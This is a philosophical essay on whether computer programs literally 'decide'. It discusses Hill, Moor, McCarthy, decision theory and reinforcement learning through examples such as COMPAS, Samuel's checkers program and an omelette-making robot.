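# Do Machines Make Decisions? The Word, the Theory and the Charge of Anthropomorphism

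## What is in dispute when someone says that a machine decided?

"The system decided that B is a higher risk than D" is an everyday way of reporting what a computer program did with two people's records. Philosophers of computing have long disputed whether such a sentence can be literally true. Critics say that deciding takes someone who sees several possibilities, judges them and settles on one by an act of will, so the sentence credits a machine with something only people do. Defenders say that "decide" also has a more modest meaning, roughly selecting one possibility after comparing several, and that many machines do that. Both sides care about the answer because people tend to look for someone to blame where they think the decision was made.

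The sentence is based on a real program, Northpointe's COMPAS, which courts in the United States have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. In 2016, ProPublica's news investigation *Machine Bias* accused the program of bias against black defendants. It pictured two defendants, Bernard Parker, whom the program had rated high risk, and Dylan Fugett, whom it had rated low risk. The ratings draw on 137 questions, answered by defendants or from criminal records, and the factors include education and employment, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Northpointe disputed the accusation and did not disclose its calculations. Two people could agree on all of these facts, and on every line of the program's code, and still disagree about whether "decided" is the right verb for what the program did.

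### Hill: someone else decided, earlier

Robin Hill, in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, makes the critics' case. Hill taught philosophy at the University of Wyoming and wrote the essay for the blog of a computing magazine; the print edition, Communications of the ACM (2018), dates it to May 2018. What provoked her was hearing reporters speak of machines that make biased decisions. She takes the claim that COMPAS "decides" that offender B is more likely to commit another crime than offender D, and spells out what a professional ought to mean by it: factors "selected, quantified, and prioritized in advance" by Northpointe's staff assign a higher number to B than to D. (Her letters fit the first names of Parker and Fugett, though she names neither.)

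Hill's general principle is that a program "implements decisions made elsewhere". She points out that a program consists of assignments of value, evaluations of expressions and jumps from one instruction to another. The code leaves no choice open, even when it uses "random" numbers, because an ordinary computer calculates them. She sets quantum computers aside as beyond her competence. Her premise is a form of determinism, the thesis that the state of a system at one time, together with the laws or code that govern it, fixes what it does next.

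Hill then tests the principle on three kinds of case that seem to count against it. In the first, programmers cannot foresee what their program will do because its conditions combine in obscure ways. She replies that the result still follows logically from what they wrote, whether or not anyone noticed beforehand. In the second, the timing of events produces a surprise, as when automatic trading programs react to one another and a share price collapses. She replies that someone determined in advance that a stock should be sold once it had lost a certain percentage of its value. She adds that a decision made then and there would have to take account of "the real time" and "the spot", which this earlier one ignores.

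Deep learning is the hardest case for Hill's view. A trained neural network has no line that reads "if unemployed, add two points". Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical values until its outputs match those that its designers have paired with a set of example inputs. Hill admits that the computer then "looks like the proximate decider", but argues that it is not one, because designers selected the examples or, where the network learns without paired examples, because someone planned to look for regularities already present in the data.

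This last reply is a larger concession than the reply about share prices. The trader chose the threshold, whereas the designer of a network chose the examples and the aim of matching them, but nobody chose the particular weights that put one person above another. Hill nearly grants this when she remarks that it may be tempting to say "no one is deciding anything". Her thesis is that the program does not decide and that some person already has. The second half is hard to defend in the case of deep learning, and if it fails while the first half holds, then neither the program nor any person decided that B is the higher risk.

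Even for simpler programs, the second half needs an extra premise. Northpointe's staff chose a way of scoring people, but they never compared B with D, whom they had presumably never heard of. To say that they made this decision, Hill has to assume that whoever settles a rule has settled every case that falls under it. The assumption seems right for an investor who tells a broker to sell at a ten per cent loss, because the investor made up his mind and the broker obeyed. It seems wrong for a parliament that passes a criminal statute, since few people would say that its members decided the case of a defendant tried ten years later. Programs range from those like the investor's order to those like the statute, and most of Hill's examples are closer to the order.

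Hill concedes that no one will use her paraphrases, although they are accurate. A dating app's announcement that it has chosen a match would become a long statement about the repeated adjustment of weights in a function of many variables. She observes that engineers never faced this problem with older machines because the language already had physical verbs for them, such as "wobbles" for a wheel and "clogs" for a fuel line. For programs she tries "fulfills" and "derives", finds them lame, and ends with "the result of the programmed assumptions is that X". That phrase has not displaced "decides", and it would fit a trained network badly, since much of what such a network does comes from data rather than from programmed assumptions.

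### Moor: computers do decide

Nearly forty years earlier, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) had defended saying that computers make decisions. He distinguishes two senses of the phrase. In the narrow sense, making a decision is arriving at a selection, whatever led up to it, as when a person picks any card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis. Moor thinks that computers can make decisions in both senses, though he says a sceptic might grant them only the narrow one, in the way that people "use" a coin toss to decide.

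His example is a program for playing checkers (draughts) written by A. L. Samuel, an early researcher in machine learning. It could not simply work out the game to the end. Samuel estimated that exploring every path would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves, which at three choices per nanosecond would take $10^{21}$ centuries. The program looked a few moves ahead instead and gave each position it could reach a score, by means of a polynomial. In its simplest form such a score is

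$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

where each $x$ measures some feature of the board, such as a configuration of pieces, and each weight $w$ fixes how much that feature counts. The program played many games, some of them against itself, changed the weights in the light of the results, and swapped features in and out from a stock that Samuel had supplied. It began as a poor player and, Moor reports, came to beat a human champion, though he adds that only a substantial record against varied opponents would establish its competence.

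Moor calls this a paradigm of decision making: the computer analyses the situation, finds the available moves, evaluates them and selects one. He does not think its use of a polynomial to evaluate moves counts against calling this a decision, since a person could play by the same polynomial, only more slowly. Samuel's program is also an early example of the kind of case that causes trouble for Hill's principle, because Samuel wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights, but the weights themselves resulted from the games. Samuel also chose the features and the aim of winning. How far those choices make the resulting moves his is a separate question about who supplies a machine's options and values.

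Moor answers the objection that deciding must be conscious by pointing out that people make many decisions unconsciously. They often choose food or clothes without knowing why, and the advertising industry spends heavily on finding out. A driver in heavy traffic makes one complicated decision after another while thinking about something else. These examples show that a decider need not be aware of a particular decision, but not that something could decide without ever being aware of anything. All of Moor's deciders are people, who are conscious most of the day, and a critic can say that the driver's habits count as decisions only because they belong to such a person.

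Another objection, close to Hill's, is that people make the decisions and use computers to do it. Moor thinks this confuses the power to decide with the ability to decide. Many people have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use a president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker. Moor thinks people can delegate the power to decide to a computer in the same way, and that they delegate control when they do. He wants to keep the verb "decide" for computers partly because he fears that people who refuse to call the computer's activity decision making will underestimate how much control they have handed over.

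So Hill and Moor have a similar worry but recommend opposite vocabularies. Hill expects that saying machines decide will hide the people responsible, while Moor expects that avoiding such talk will hide the transfer of control. Moor still holds that responsibility stays with people. He writes that "One cannot sue a computer", and that computers may be causally responsible for their decisions but are not morally or legally responsible.

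They are also discussing different programs. As Hill describes it, COMPAS combines weighted factors into a score, as the first half of Samuel's program does. Samuel's program then makes a move, whereas COMPAS stops at the score and a judge or an official does whatever comes next. According to Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), Northpointe did not design the tool for determining sentences and warns against using it in sentencing decisions. The difference is easy to miss in English, because "decide" can mean either deciding *that* something is so or deciding *to do* something. Moor defines even the narrow sense as the selection of a course of action, and a risk score is not obviously a course of action. If a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority, Moor regards the announcement as a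 deception. A defender of machine decisions could therefore accept the verb for checkers and join Hill in rejecting it for B and D.

### The terms

In the ordinary sense, a person decides by settling a question about what to do, for reasons that the person can own and answer for. In the technical sense, a decision is the selection of one act from those available, according to a ranking of their expected results. This sense implies nothing about consciousness or will. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, usually bases the ranking on expected utility. An option, or alternative, is an act that the selector could perform in the situation. Samuel's program fits the technical sense well, but its code fixed the move, so Hill's determinism raises the question of whether it had options in the full meaning of "could perform". Moor does not discuss this question.

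*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the word even more loosely, stipulating that a "decision" is the output, finding or outcome of a computational procedure. By that standard, COMPAS decided that B is the higher risk, and a pocket calculator decides that seven times eight is fifty-six. The definition is harmless in a report about discrimination, where the concern is who gets the loan. But it can't support a claim that machines choose, because it leaves out the comparison of alternatives.

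Critics use "anthropomorphism" to mean attributing human characteristics to something that lacks them. Researchers often define it without requiring that the characteristics be absent. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and Egede, 2025) defines it as the attribution of humanlike qualities to non-human objects or entities, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) applies the word whether or not the system really has the capacities in question. An anthropomorphic sentence can therefore be true under the researchers' definition but must be false under the critics'. This means critics have to show that the machine did not decide before they can call "the machine decided" anthropomorphic, so they cannot use the label as evidence that it didn't.

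Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, identify anthropomorphic language by two practical marks: a verb strongly associated with human activity, and a sentence that presents the system as an agent when it could present it as a tool. "The model decides" is among their examples. When they edited a magazine article to remove such language, a remark that nobody understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do" became one that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The new wording is safer, but it runs into the problem of Hill's missing verb. It is vaguer, because the reader no longer learns that the puzzle is why a model produces one output and not another.

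The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program will usually do better by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits. Freire and colleagues present the stance as a strategy for prediction and explanation that assumes nothing about what the system really is. Both sides can therefore use it, and a critic can predict a program's "decisions" this way while still denying that it makes any.

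### Four positions

With these terms in hand, four views of the sentence about B and D come apart:

1. It can be literally true in the ordinary sense: the program settled the question much as a parole officer might have.
2. It can be literally true in a technical sense, which says nothing about a mind.
3. It is false if taken literally, but it is a convenient shorthand for a longer and accurate statement.
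4. It is an error, and a harmful one, because hearers take it literally.

Moor comes closest to claiming that machines decide in the ordinary sense. He appeals to how people actually decide, and he discusses MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. MYCIN used more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. But giving a reason on request is less than answering for it, and Moor does not require computers to answer for anything. If the ordinary sense includes answering for one's reasons, his argument shows at most that computers decide in the technical sense.

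Hill thinks such language is shorthand when her colleagues use it and a harmful error when the news does. She doubts that many programmers seriously take the intentional stance toward their programs, and thinks they talk this way because it is quick. The public, she says, misunderstands "literal[ly], and serious[ly]". Freire and colleagues accept mentalistic words as useful shorthand if their scope is explicit, but they recall an old warning about "wishful mnemonics", which can mislead professionals too: a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to feel that it understands. Hill offers no data on whether the public is as badly misled as she supposes. Hou and colleagues tested 815 readers and found that anthropomorphic wording made no substantial difference to the readers' views of AI after a single reading.

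Evidence of that sort can help to choose between the view that "decided" is shorthand and the view that it is a harmful error. Both views hold that the sentence is false, but they differ over how it affects hearers. The evidence has no bearing on whether the sentence is true. Someone could consistently hold that a program decides in the technical sense and that newspapers should avoid saying so.

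Opponents of automation, like its enthusiasts, say that machines decide. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and fierce critic of his own field, wrote in 1976 that computers can make judicial decisions but ought not to be given the task. He would not call this "judgment" because, as *Judging Computation* quotes him, a computer would reach its decision "by the application of logic only". A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces, states that since a computer cannot be held accountable, it "must never make a management decision". The rule would be pointless if computers could not make decisions. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue against optimism about automated decisions concerning people on the ground that "Machines decide fundamentally differently".

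Some writers still deny outright that machines make decisions. *Algorithms Don't Make Decisions! (2020)* claims that computation can never make a decision. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory that a worker starts with a button. A part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that nobody designed. Calderonio concludes that the machines "didn't decide to adapt, they only executed a program". The word "only" assumes that executing a program and making a decision exclude each other. Samuel's program also executed a program when it picked a move, and Moor, who knew this, took it to be a description of how the computer decided. Calderonio's conclusion therefore needs an argument about what a decision requires that executing a program can't provide.

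## What does decision theory mean by a decision?

The technical sense of "decision" comes from decision theory, whose mathematics contains no reference to minds. How neutral that makes the word depends partly on what the numbers in the formulas represent, which decision theorists disagree about.

### The sixth egg

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, set out the best-known version of the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and illustrated it with a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

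Savage's analysis starts from states and outcomes. States are the ways the world might be that the cook cannot control and is unsure about. Here the two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten, and Briggs (2014) stresses in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* that exactly one of them holds. Outcomes are what the cook ends up with and cares about. An act is a pairing of each state with an outcome. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak describes breaking the egg into the bowl as the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and an omelette to throw away if it is rotten. An act in this sense does not include the cook's hand movements or thoughts.

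Each outcome also has a utility, a number for how highly the cook ranks it, and each state has a probability. The utilities in this table are illustrative.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette: 10 | no omelette: 0 |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 7 | five-egg omelette: 8 |

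No row is best in both columns, so the cook has to weigh the columns against each other. The expected utility of an act $f$ is the average of its utilities, with each state counting in proportion to its probability:

$$U(f) = \sum_i P(s_i)\, u(f(s_i))$$

Here $s_i$ stands for the states, $P(s_i)$ for their probabilities, and $u(f(s_i))$ for the utility of the outcome that $f$ leads to in each state. The rule of maximising expected utility is to choose an act for which this sum is highest. If the cook gives the egg a 0.9 chance of being good, the sums are:

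- bowl: $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.0$
- saucer: $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 7 = 8.8$
- throw away: $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 8 = 7.1$

The bowl has the highest sum, by a narrow margin. If the egg is good with probability $p$, the sums are $10p$ for the bowl, $7 + 2p$ for the saucer and $8 - p$ for throwing the egg away. The saucer is therefore best when $p$ is between one third and 0.875, and throwing the egg away is best when $p$ is below one third.

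The same table and calculation would work if a kitchen robot did the cooking. Its camera might supply the probability and its engineers the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an "agent" as an entity, usually a person, that is capable of deliberation and action, so a critic could argue that the robot doesn't count as one. But the definition only describes whom the theorists have in mind, and the formula doesn't use it.

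### Where the numbers come from

The utilities carry more information than a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose washing a saucer bothers the cook slightly less, so that a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash is worth 9.5 instead of 9. The outcomes are still in the same order, but the saucer now scores 9.25 at $p = 0.9$ and beats the bowl. So the distances between the utilities matter, and they need a definition.

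The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this in 1944 with lotteries, an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. If the ruined omelette is set at 0 and the perfect one at 10, a utility of 9 for the omelette with a saucer to wash means that the cook would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a lottery with a 0.9 chance of the perfect omelette and a 0.1 chance of ruin. The choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by four and adding one would change none of the cook's choices. For the same reason, the cook's 10 cannot be compared with the robot's 10.

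This method presupposes that the cook evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what has to be true of someone's preferences for that to hold. They stated four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
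- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them.

They then proved a *representation theorem*. A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The person need not know the function, but an observer could in principle work it out from enough of the person's choices between pairs of lotteries.

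Unlike a lottery, an egg has no stated odds. *On rereading Savage (2021)* explains that earlier betting arguments took the value of money for granted and derived probabilities, that von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities for granted and derived utilities, and that Savage derived both from one set of axioms. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage went further and made this kind of preference the definition of thinking one event more likely than another.

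Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including an act that yields a perfect omelette if the egg is rotten and a ruined one if it is good. No cook could perform that act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result. The requirement matters for machines because a robot that only ever selects from three acts will never make most of the choices Savage would need to infer its probabilities and utilities. An engineer may find those probabilities and utilities written in the robot's code, but the theorem does not cover that kind of evidence.

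### Two robots that never disagree

Imagine two kitchen robots. The calculating robot estimates the probability that an egg is good, works out the three sums and performs the act with the highest sum. The threshold robot has a freshness sensor and two cut-offs. It puts the egg in the bowl if the reading is above the upper cut-off, in the bin if it is below the lower one, and in the saucer if it is in between. If its engineers have set the cut-offs at the readings that correspond to probabilities of 0.875 and one third, and both robots judge freshness equally well, they will do the same thing with every egg.

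Both robots choose as if they maximised expected utility, but only one calculates it. This makes no difference to the standard theory. Another encyclopedia article, *Decision Theory*, explains that expected utility is meant as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself, so rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise it. People could differ in the same way as the robots. Buchak mentions the philosopher Lyle Zynda's example of someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who follows a rule other than maximising expected utility, yet has the same preferences as someone who does maximise it.

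So a machine's behaviour can fit the theory without showing how the machine produces it. The calculating robot plainly makes decisions in the technical sense, because it selects an act according to a ranking of expected results. One could say of the threshold robot, as Hill does of COMPAS, that people did the ranking in advance. The engineers compared the acts when they set the cut-offs, and the robot only compares a sensor reading with two numbers.

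The theory can also be made to fit any behaviour. Ramsey assumed that a person's preferences satisfied the axioms and used them to infer beliefs and desires, and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis later developed this into a general account of how people interpret one another. The approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but assigns numbers to beliefs and desires. Buchak points out that if an interpreter lets nothing count as a violation of the axioms, the resulting interpretations are uninformative. If a robot drops an egg on the floor, an interpreter can always credit the robot with a utility function that ranks eggs on the floor above omelettes. The claim that a machine maximises something has content only if one has settled beforehand what counts as an outcome, which is harder than it looks.

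### Summaries of choices or states of mind?

Economists have long argued about the difference between the two robots as it applies to people. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs in economic theories are only constructs that redescribe behaviour. Mentalism is the opposing view that theories about preferences and beliefs capture real phenomena, as theories about electrons do. The best-known recent defence of behaviourism is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 paper in favour of "mindless economics". They hold that only choices should count as evidence and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, an economist could not ask which of the two robots really has utilities.

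Dietrich and List reply that a theory's evidence and its subject matter are different things. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Their main argument for mentalism is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories posit, unless they have reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic choice posit something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally take them to be real. Dietrich and List recognise that critics might deny that economics is a normal science of this kind.

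The argument is less straightforward for machines. A utility function may be the best available explanation of a person's choices, but anyone can read the threshold robot's program, and its sensor reading and two cut-offs explain everything the robot does with eggs. Dietrich and List deny that explanations in terms of brain processes must replace psychological explanations of people, and a defender of machine preferences could say the same about code. But the psychological explanation would then have to reveal some pattern that is hard to see in the code alone, and a program with two cut-offs contains little that is hard to see.

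But mentalism need not exclude machines. Dietrich and List identify mental states by what they do for an agent. Beliefs represent features of the world, and preferences motivate action. They set aside what such states feel like because they think economics, as a science of behaviour, is mostly concerned with their functions. By that standard, the calculating robot arguably has something like a belief about the egg and a preference among omelettes. The critics' idea of a decision requires more, and someone who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs will say that Dietrich and List have left out part of what a belief is.

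*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a different objection, that hypotheses about functional roles reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, the two robots have the same mental states after all. I think that depends on which inputs one considers, because eggs are not the only kind, and a change in the kitchen shows the difference between the robots.

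Suppose the cook runs out of washing-up liquid, which lowers the utilities in the saucer row by one, to 8 and 6. If an engineer changes those two entries in the calculating robot, the point at which it switches between bowl and saucer moves from 0.875 to 0.75, and the point at which it switches between saucer and bin moves from one third to two thirds. The threshold robot has no such entries, so it will go on using saucers as before until somebody works out new cut-offs for it. Although the robots matched on every egg, they differed in how they would respond to a change in the utilities.

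Other philosophers think the right interpretation depends on what the theory is used for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalistic reading for describing how people choose, but argues that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for the theory of how they ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends a behavioural reading of preference even for those who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires. Buchak describes a position in between, on which a person's utilities are psychologically real but partly constituted by their preferences.

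Someone who wants to say that machines decide, without committing to a theory of mind, will find the behavioural reading easier to defend, but that reading makes the claim weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that if preferences merely represent choices, and some choice is inevitable, the completeness axiom is automatically satisfied. On this reading, a program that has to return an answer has a preference simply because it returns one, even on a question that a person may be unable to answer, such as whether a career in law is better than one in music.

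### How computer science took over the vocabulary

Herbert Simon, who later helped to found artificial intelligence, had already broadened the word "decision" when he wrote about offices in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He uses "selection" to mean only that a person who follows one course of action gives up others, without implying a conscious or deliberate process. In this sense, a typist whose finger goes to the right key by trained reflex has selected that key.

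Simon's usage is broader than the technical sense, because the typist does not rank the keys. He also doubted that people maximise. He proposed instead that they satisfice, which means they accept an option that is good enough, and Dietrich and List cite this as a serious rival to theories of maximisation. A satisficing cook might always use the saucer because it never ruins an omelette. Simon's definition supports the part of the defenders' case that says selection does not have to be conscious. It doesn't show that everything that selects also compares, and his typist, like Moor's driver, is a person.

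*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. An agent therefore need not be a person. Nor does it have to deliberate, which the philosophers' encyclopedia makes part of its definition. For every possible history of what it has perceived, a rational agent selects an act that is expected to maximise a performance measure, given that history and its built-in knowledge. Since rationality here depends on which act the agent selects and not on how it selects it, the threshold robot can be as rational as the calculating robot. The performance measure may exist only in the designer's specification.

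In reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by reward, the corresponding term is a *policy*: a rule that assigns to each situation an act, or a probability for each available act. Training adjusts the policy so as to increase the total reward that the program can expect. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking act $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, the best policy is

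$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

that is, in each situation, take an act with the highest $Q$. This is the cook's rule with reward in place of utility. One word has changed its meaning, though. Savage's states are what the cook is unsure about, whereas a state in reinforcement learning is usually the situation in which the program finds itself, such as an unbroken egg in front of the camera.

Suppose a third robot learns this way, with the numbers in the omelette table as rewards, and nine in ten of its eggs are good. Its average reward will approach 9.0 for the bowl and 8.8 for the saucer, so it will eventually favour the bowl. Because this gap is so small and a ruined omelette loses so much reward, the robot may need something like a thousand eggs to find this out reliably. It never has to store the probability that an egg is good. Some training methods adjust the policy directly, without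 storing even the average rewards. A trained policy can therefore choose as the theory recommends without containing anything an engineer could identify as a probability or a utility.

Writers on AI often apply the vocabulary of decision theory to machines without examining the assumptions behind it. Marwala (2017), in *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that decisions by artificially intelligent machines are more rational than people's and will make markets more rational too. He takes it for granted that the machines make decisions. His example is a choice of flights from Johannesburg to New York, in which the utility of a route is one divided by its duration. The direct flight takes 18 hours, the route through Paris 26 and the route through Dubai 36, so the direct flight has the highest utility.

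When the durations are certain, any measure that favours shorter flights gives the same answer. When they are uncertain, different measures can give different answers. Suppose a ticket gives an even chance of an 18-hour journey or a 36-hour one. Its expected utility by Marwala's measure is about 0.042, which is better than the 0.038 of the route through Paris. But its expected duration is 27 hours, which is worse than the 26 hours through Paris. Neither measure is a mistake, but someone who writes one of them into a program has given it an attitude to risk, perhaps without noticing, and calling the result "more rational" hides that choice.

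### What the technical sense leaves out

Decision theory ranks acts, but ranking acts is not the same as choosing one. Buchak takes preference to be more basic than choice and regards the relation between them as an open question. When acts tie, the ranking does not determine what to do. At $p = 0.875$, the bowl and the saucer both score 8.75, so the theory permits either, but the cook still has to use one of them. A program might take whichever tied act comes first in its list. People who think of deciding as an exercise of will are thinking of this step from ranking to act, which the formulas do not describe. Defenders of the theory can reply that most cases involve no tie and so leave nothing for the will to do, but even without a tie, a person can see which act is best and fail to do it.

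The theory also starts from a table that someone has already drawn up. Savage's cook begins with three acts and two states, but much of the difficulty in an actual decision is thinking of the acts and noticing the states. Listing an act also doesn't show that the chooser could have performed it. The computer scientist John McCarthy later tried to settle that question for deterministic programs with his own formulas. And the technical sense of "decision" requires so little that critics quickly bring up the thermostat, which selects between on and off.

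### Can a theory of how one ought to choose be neutral?

*Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) describes its subject as the study of how choices "are and should be made". The words "should be made" bring in a normative judgement, one about what is right or required, so the theory may seem unsuitable as a source of neutral vocabulary.

Decision theory has steadily placed fewer restrictions on what people should want. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble by the average amount of money it would bring. That implies that a person should be indifferent between keeping their last dollar and staking it on an even chance of two dollars, even if losing means going hungry. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with its utility, which grows more slowly as a person gets richer, but he gave everyone the same utility function. Savage leaves both the utilities and the probabilities to the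 chooser, so even a cook who prefers ruined omelettes can satisfy his axioms.

The theory is far from neutral about how to handle risk. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like these, in which one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between 2,400 dollars on tickets 1 to 34 and 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people now prefer the chance of 2,500 dollars. But the second choice only removes 2,400 dollars from both options on tickets 35 to 100, so by the independence axiom the preference should not change. No utility function fits both answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that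 many people find the axiom compelling and still see nothing irrational in the answers.

Anyone who calls those answers irrational takes a side about how people should choose, but someone who reports that a robot selected the bowl because the bowl had the highest expected utility does not. The report would still be true if maximising expected utility were a bad rule, or if the robot's utilities were appalling. So the technical sense of "decision" can be neutral even though the theory behind it is not, as long as nobody treats "the machine decided rationally" as if it were as neutral a description as "the machine decided".

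The normative part of the theory fits machines less well than the descriptive part. A standard defence of transitivity is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a little for each swap and can end up with the original item and less money, which is a loss by that person's own standards. A trading program with circular preferences would lose money in the same way, but the money would belong to its owner, and it is not obvious that the program has standards of its own by which it would be worse off. Buchak distinguishes using the theory to guide one's own actions from using it to assess someone else's. An engineer can use the axioms to assess the trading program and find it defective, but the advice to avoid circular preferences would guide the engineer rather than the program, since the engineer can understand it and rewrite the code.

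## Can a deterministic program have alternatives?

Even in the technical sense, a decision requires options, and options are acts that the selector could perform. A critic can therefore accept that deciding needs no mind and still deny that programs do it:

1. Something makes a decision only if there are at least two acts that it could perform.
2. A program's code, stored data and input together fix what it does next.
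3. If they fix what it does next, there is nothing else that it could do.
4. Therefore a program never makes a decision.

The argument is a fuller version of Hill's claim that code leaves no choice open. The first premise follows from the definition of a decision, and the second is true of ordinary computers. Whether the third is true depends on what "could" means.

Random numbers do not easily give a program alternatives, because, as Hill pointed out, an ordinary computer calculates them. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes an example from the philosophers Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, in which a computer plays a varied series of chess games. If someone switched it off and restarted it with the same program, it would play exactly the same series again. An engineer could make the second premise false by connecting the computer to a Geiger counter, but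 a program that moves its queen because an atom decayed seems no closer to deciding than a deterministic one.

### McCarthy's two stages

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", accepted determinism but rejected the third premise. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) describes a system that acts in two deterministic stages. It first computes which actions are possible and what each would lead to, then performs the one whose result it prefers. McCarthy calls this capacity simple deterministic free will, and suggests that readers who object to that name on philosophical grounds call it imitation free will.

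McCarthy writes the theory in the situation calculus, a logical notation for actions and their effects. $Result(a, s)$ stands for the situation that follows if the actor does $a$ in situation $s$. A list of such results is a nondeterministic theory, because it gives the consequences of every action without specifying which action will occur. The second stage adds a rule for picking between two actions:

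$$Choose(actor, a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } Prefers(actor, Result(a_1, s), Result(a_2, s)) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In words, the choice is the first action if the actor prefers its result to the result of the second, and otherwise it is the second action. A further formula states that the chosen action is the one that occurs:

$$Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a_1, a_2, s)), s)$$

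McCarthy applies this to "greedy John", who has two actions open to him and prefers any situation in which he is richer. $A_1$ would leave him with 2 million dollars and $A_2$ with 1 million, so he prefers the result of $A_1$. $Choose$ therefore returns $A_1$, and it follows that John does $A_1$.

John's action follows strictly from the premises, but one of those premises is about what would have happened if he had done $A_2$. Without it, there is nothing to compare with the 2 million dollars, and nobody could derive that he does $A_1$. McCarthy's answer to the objection is that determinism does not remove the alternatives in a system of this kind, because the action is determined partly by what the alternatives would have led to.

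The formulas also determine what happens in a tie. If both actions would leave John equally rich, he does $A_2$, only because it comes second in the formula. McCarthy adds that introducing more actions, or making their results probabilistic or quantum, would not change the nature of the theory. The results are rough sketches that the agent uses for its own purposes, not complete futures, and John's sketches contain only an amount of money.

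### The lookup table

Under McCarthy's theory, one program can have simple deterministic free will while another that behaves identically lacks it. The usual program for tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) examines the available moves and their possible consequences. The game has so few positions, however, that a programmer could store a move for each one in a table. A program that looked up its moves would play the same games as the one that searched, but McCarthy denies that it would have this kind of free will. Whether a system has it, he writes, "depends on its structure and not just on its behavior".

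He would say the same about the calculating robot and the threshold robot in the kitchen. Such tables also exist outside thought experiments. The computer scientist Ken Thompson has built chess programs that look up their moves in endings with five or fewer pieces.

Someone or something compared the options before the table was filled in, as with the threshold robot's cut-offs. A search program could have done this, in which case Hill's "elsewhere" is another program and not a person.

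A table listing a move for every chess position would be far too large to build, so McCarthy conjectures that any successful chess program has to compare alternatives. Good play is therefore evidence that a program compares alternatives if the game is big enough, but not in tic-tac-toe, where a program can play well by looking up its moves in a table.

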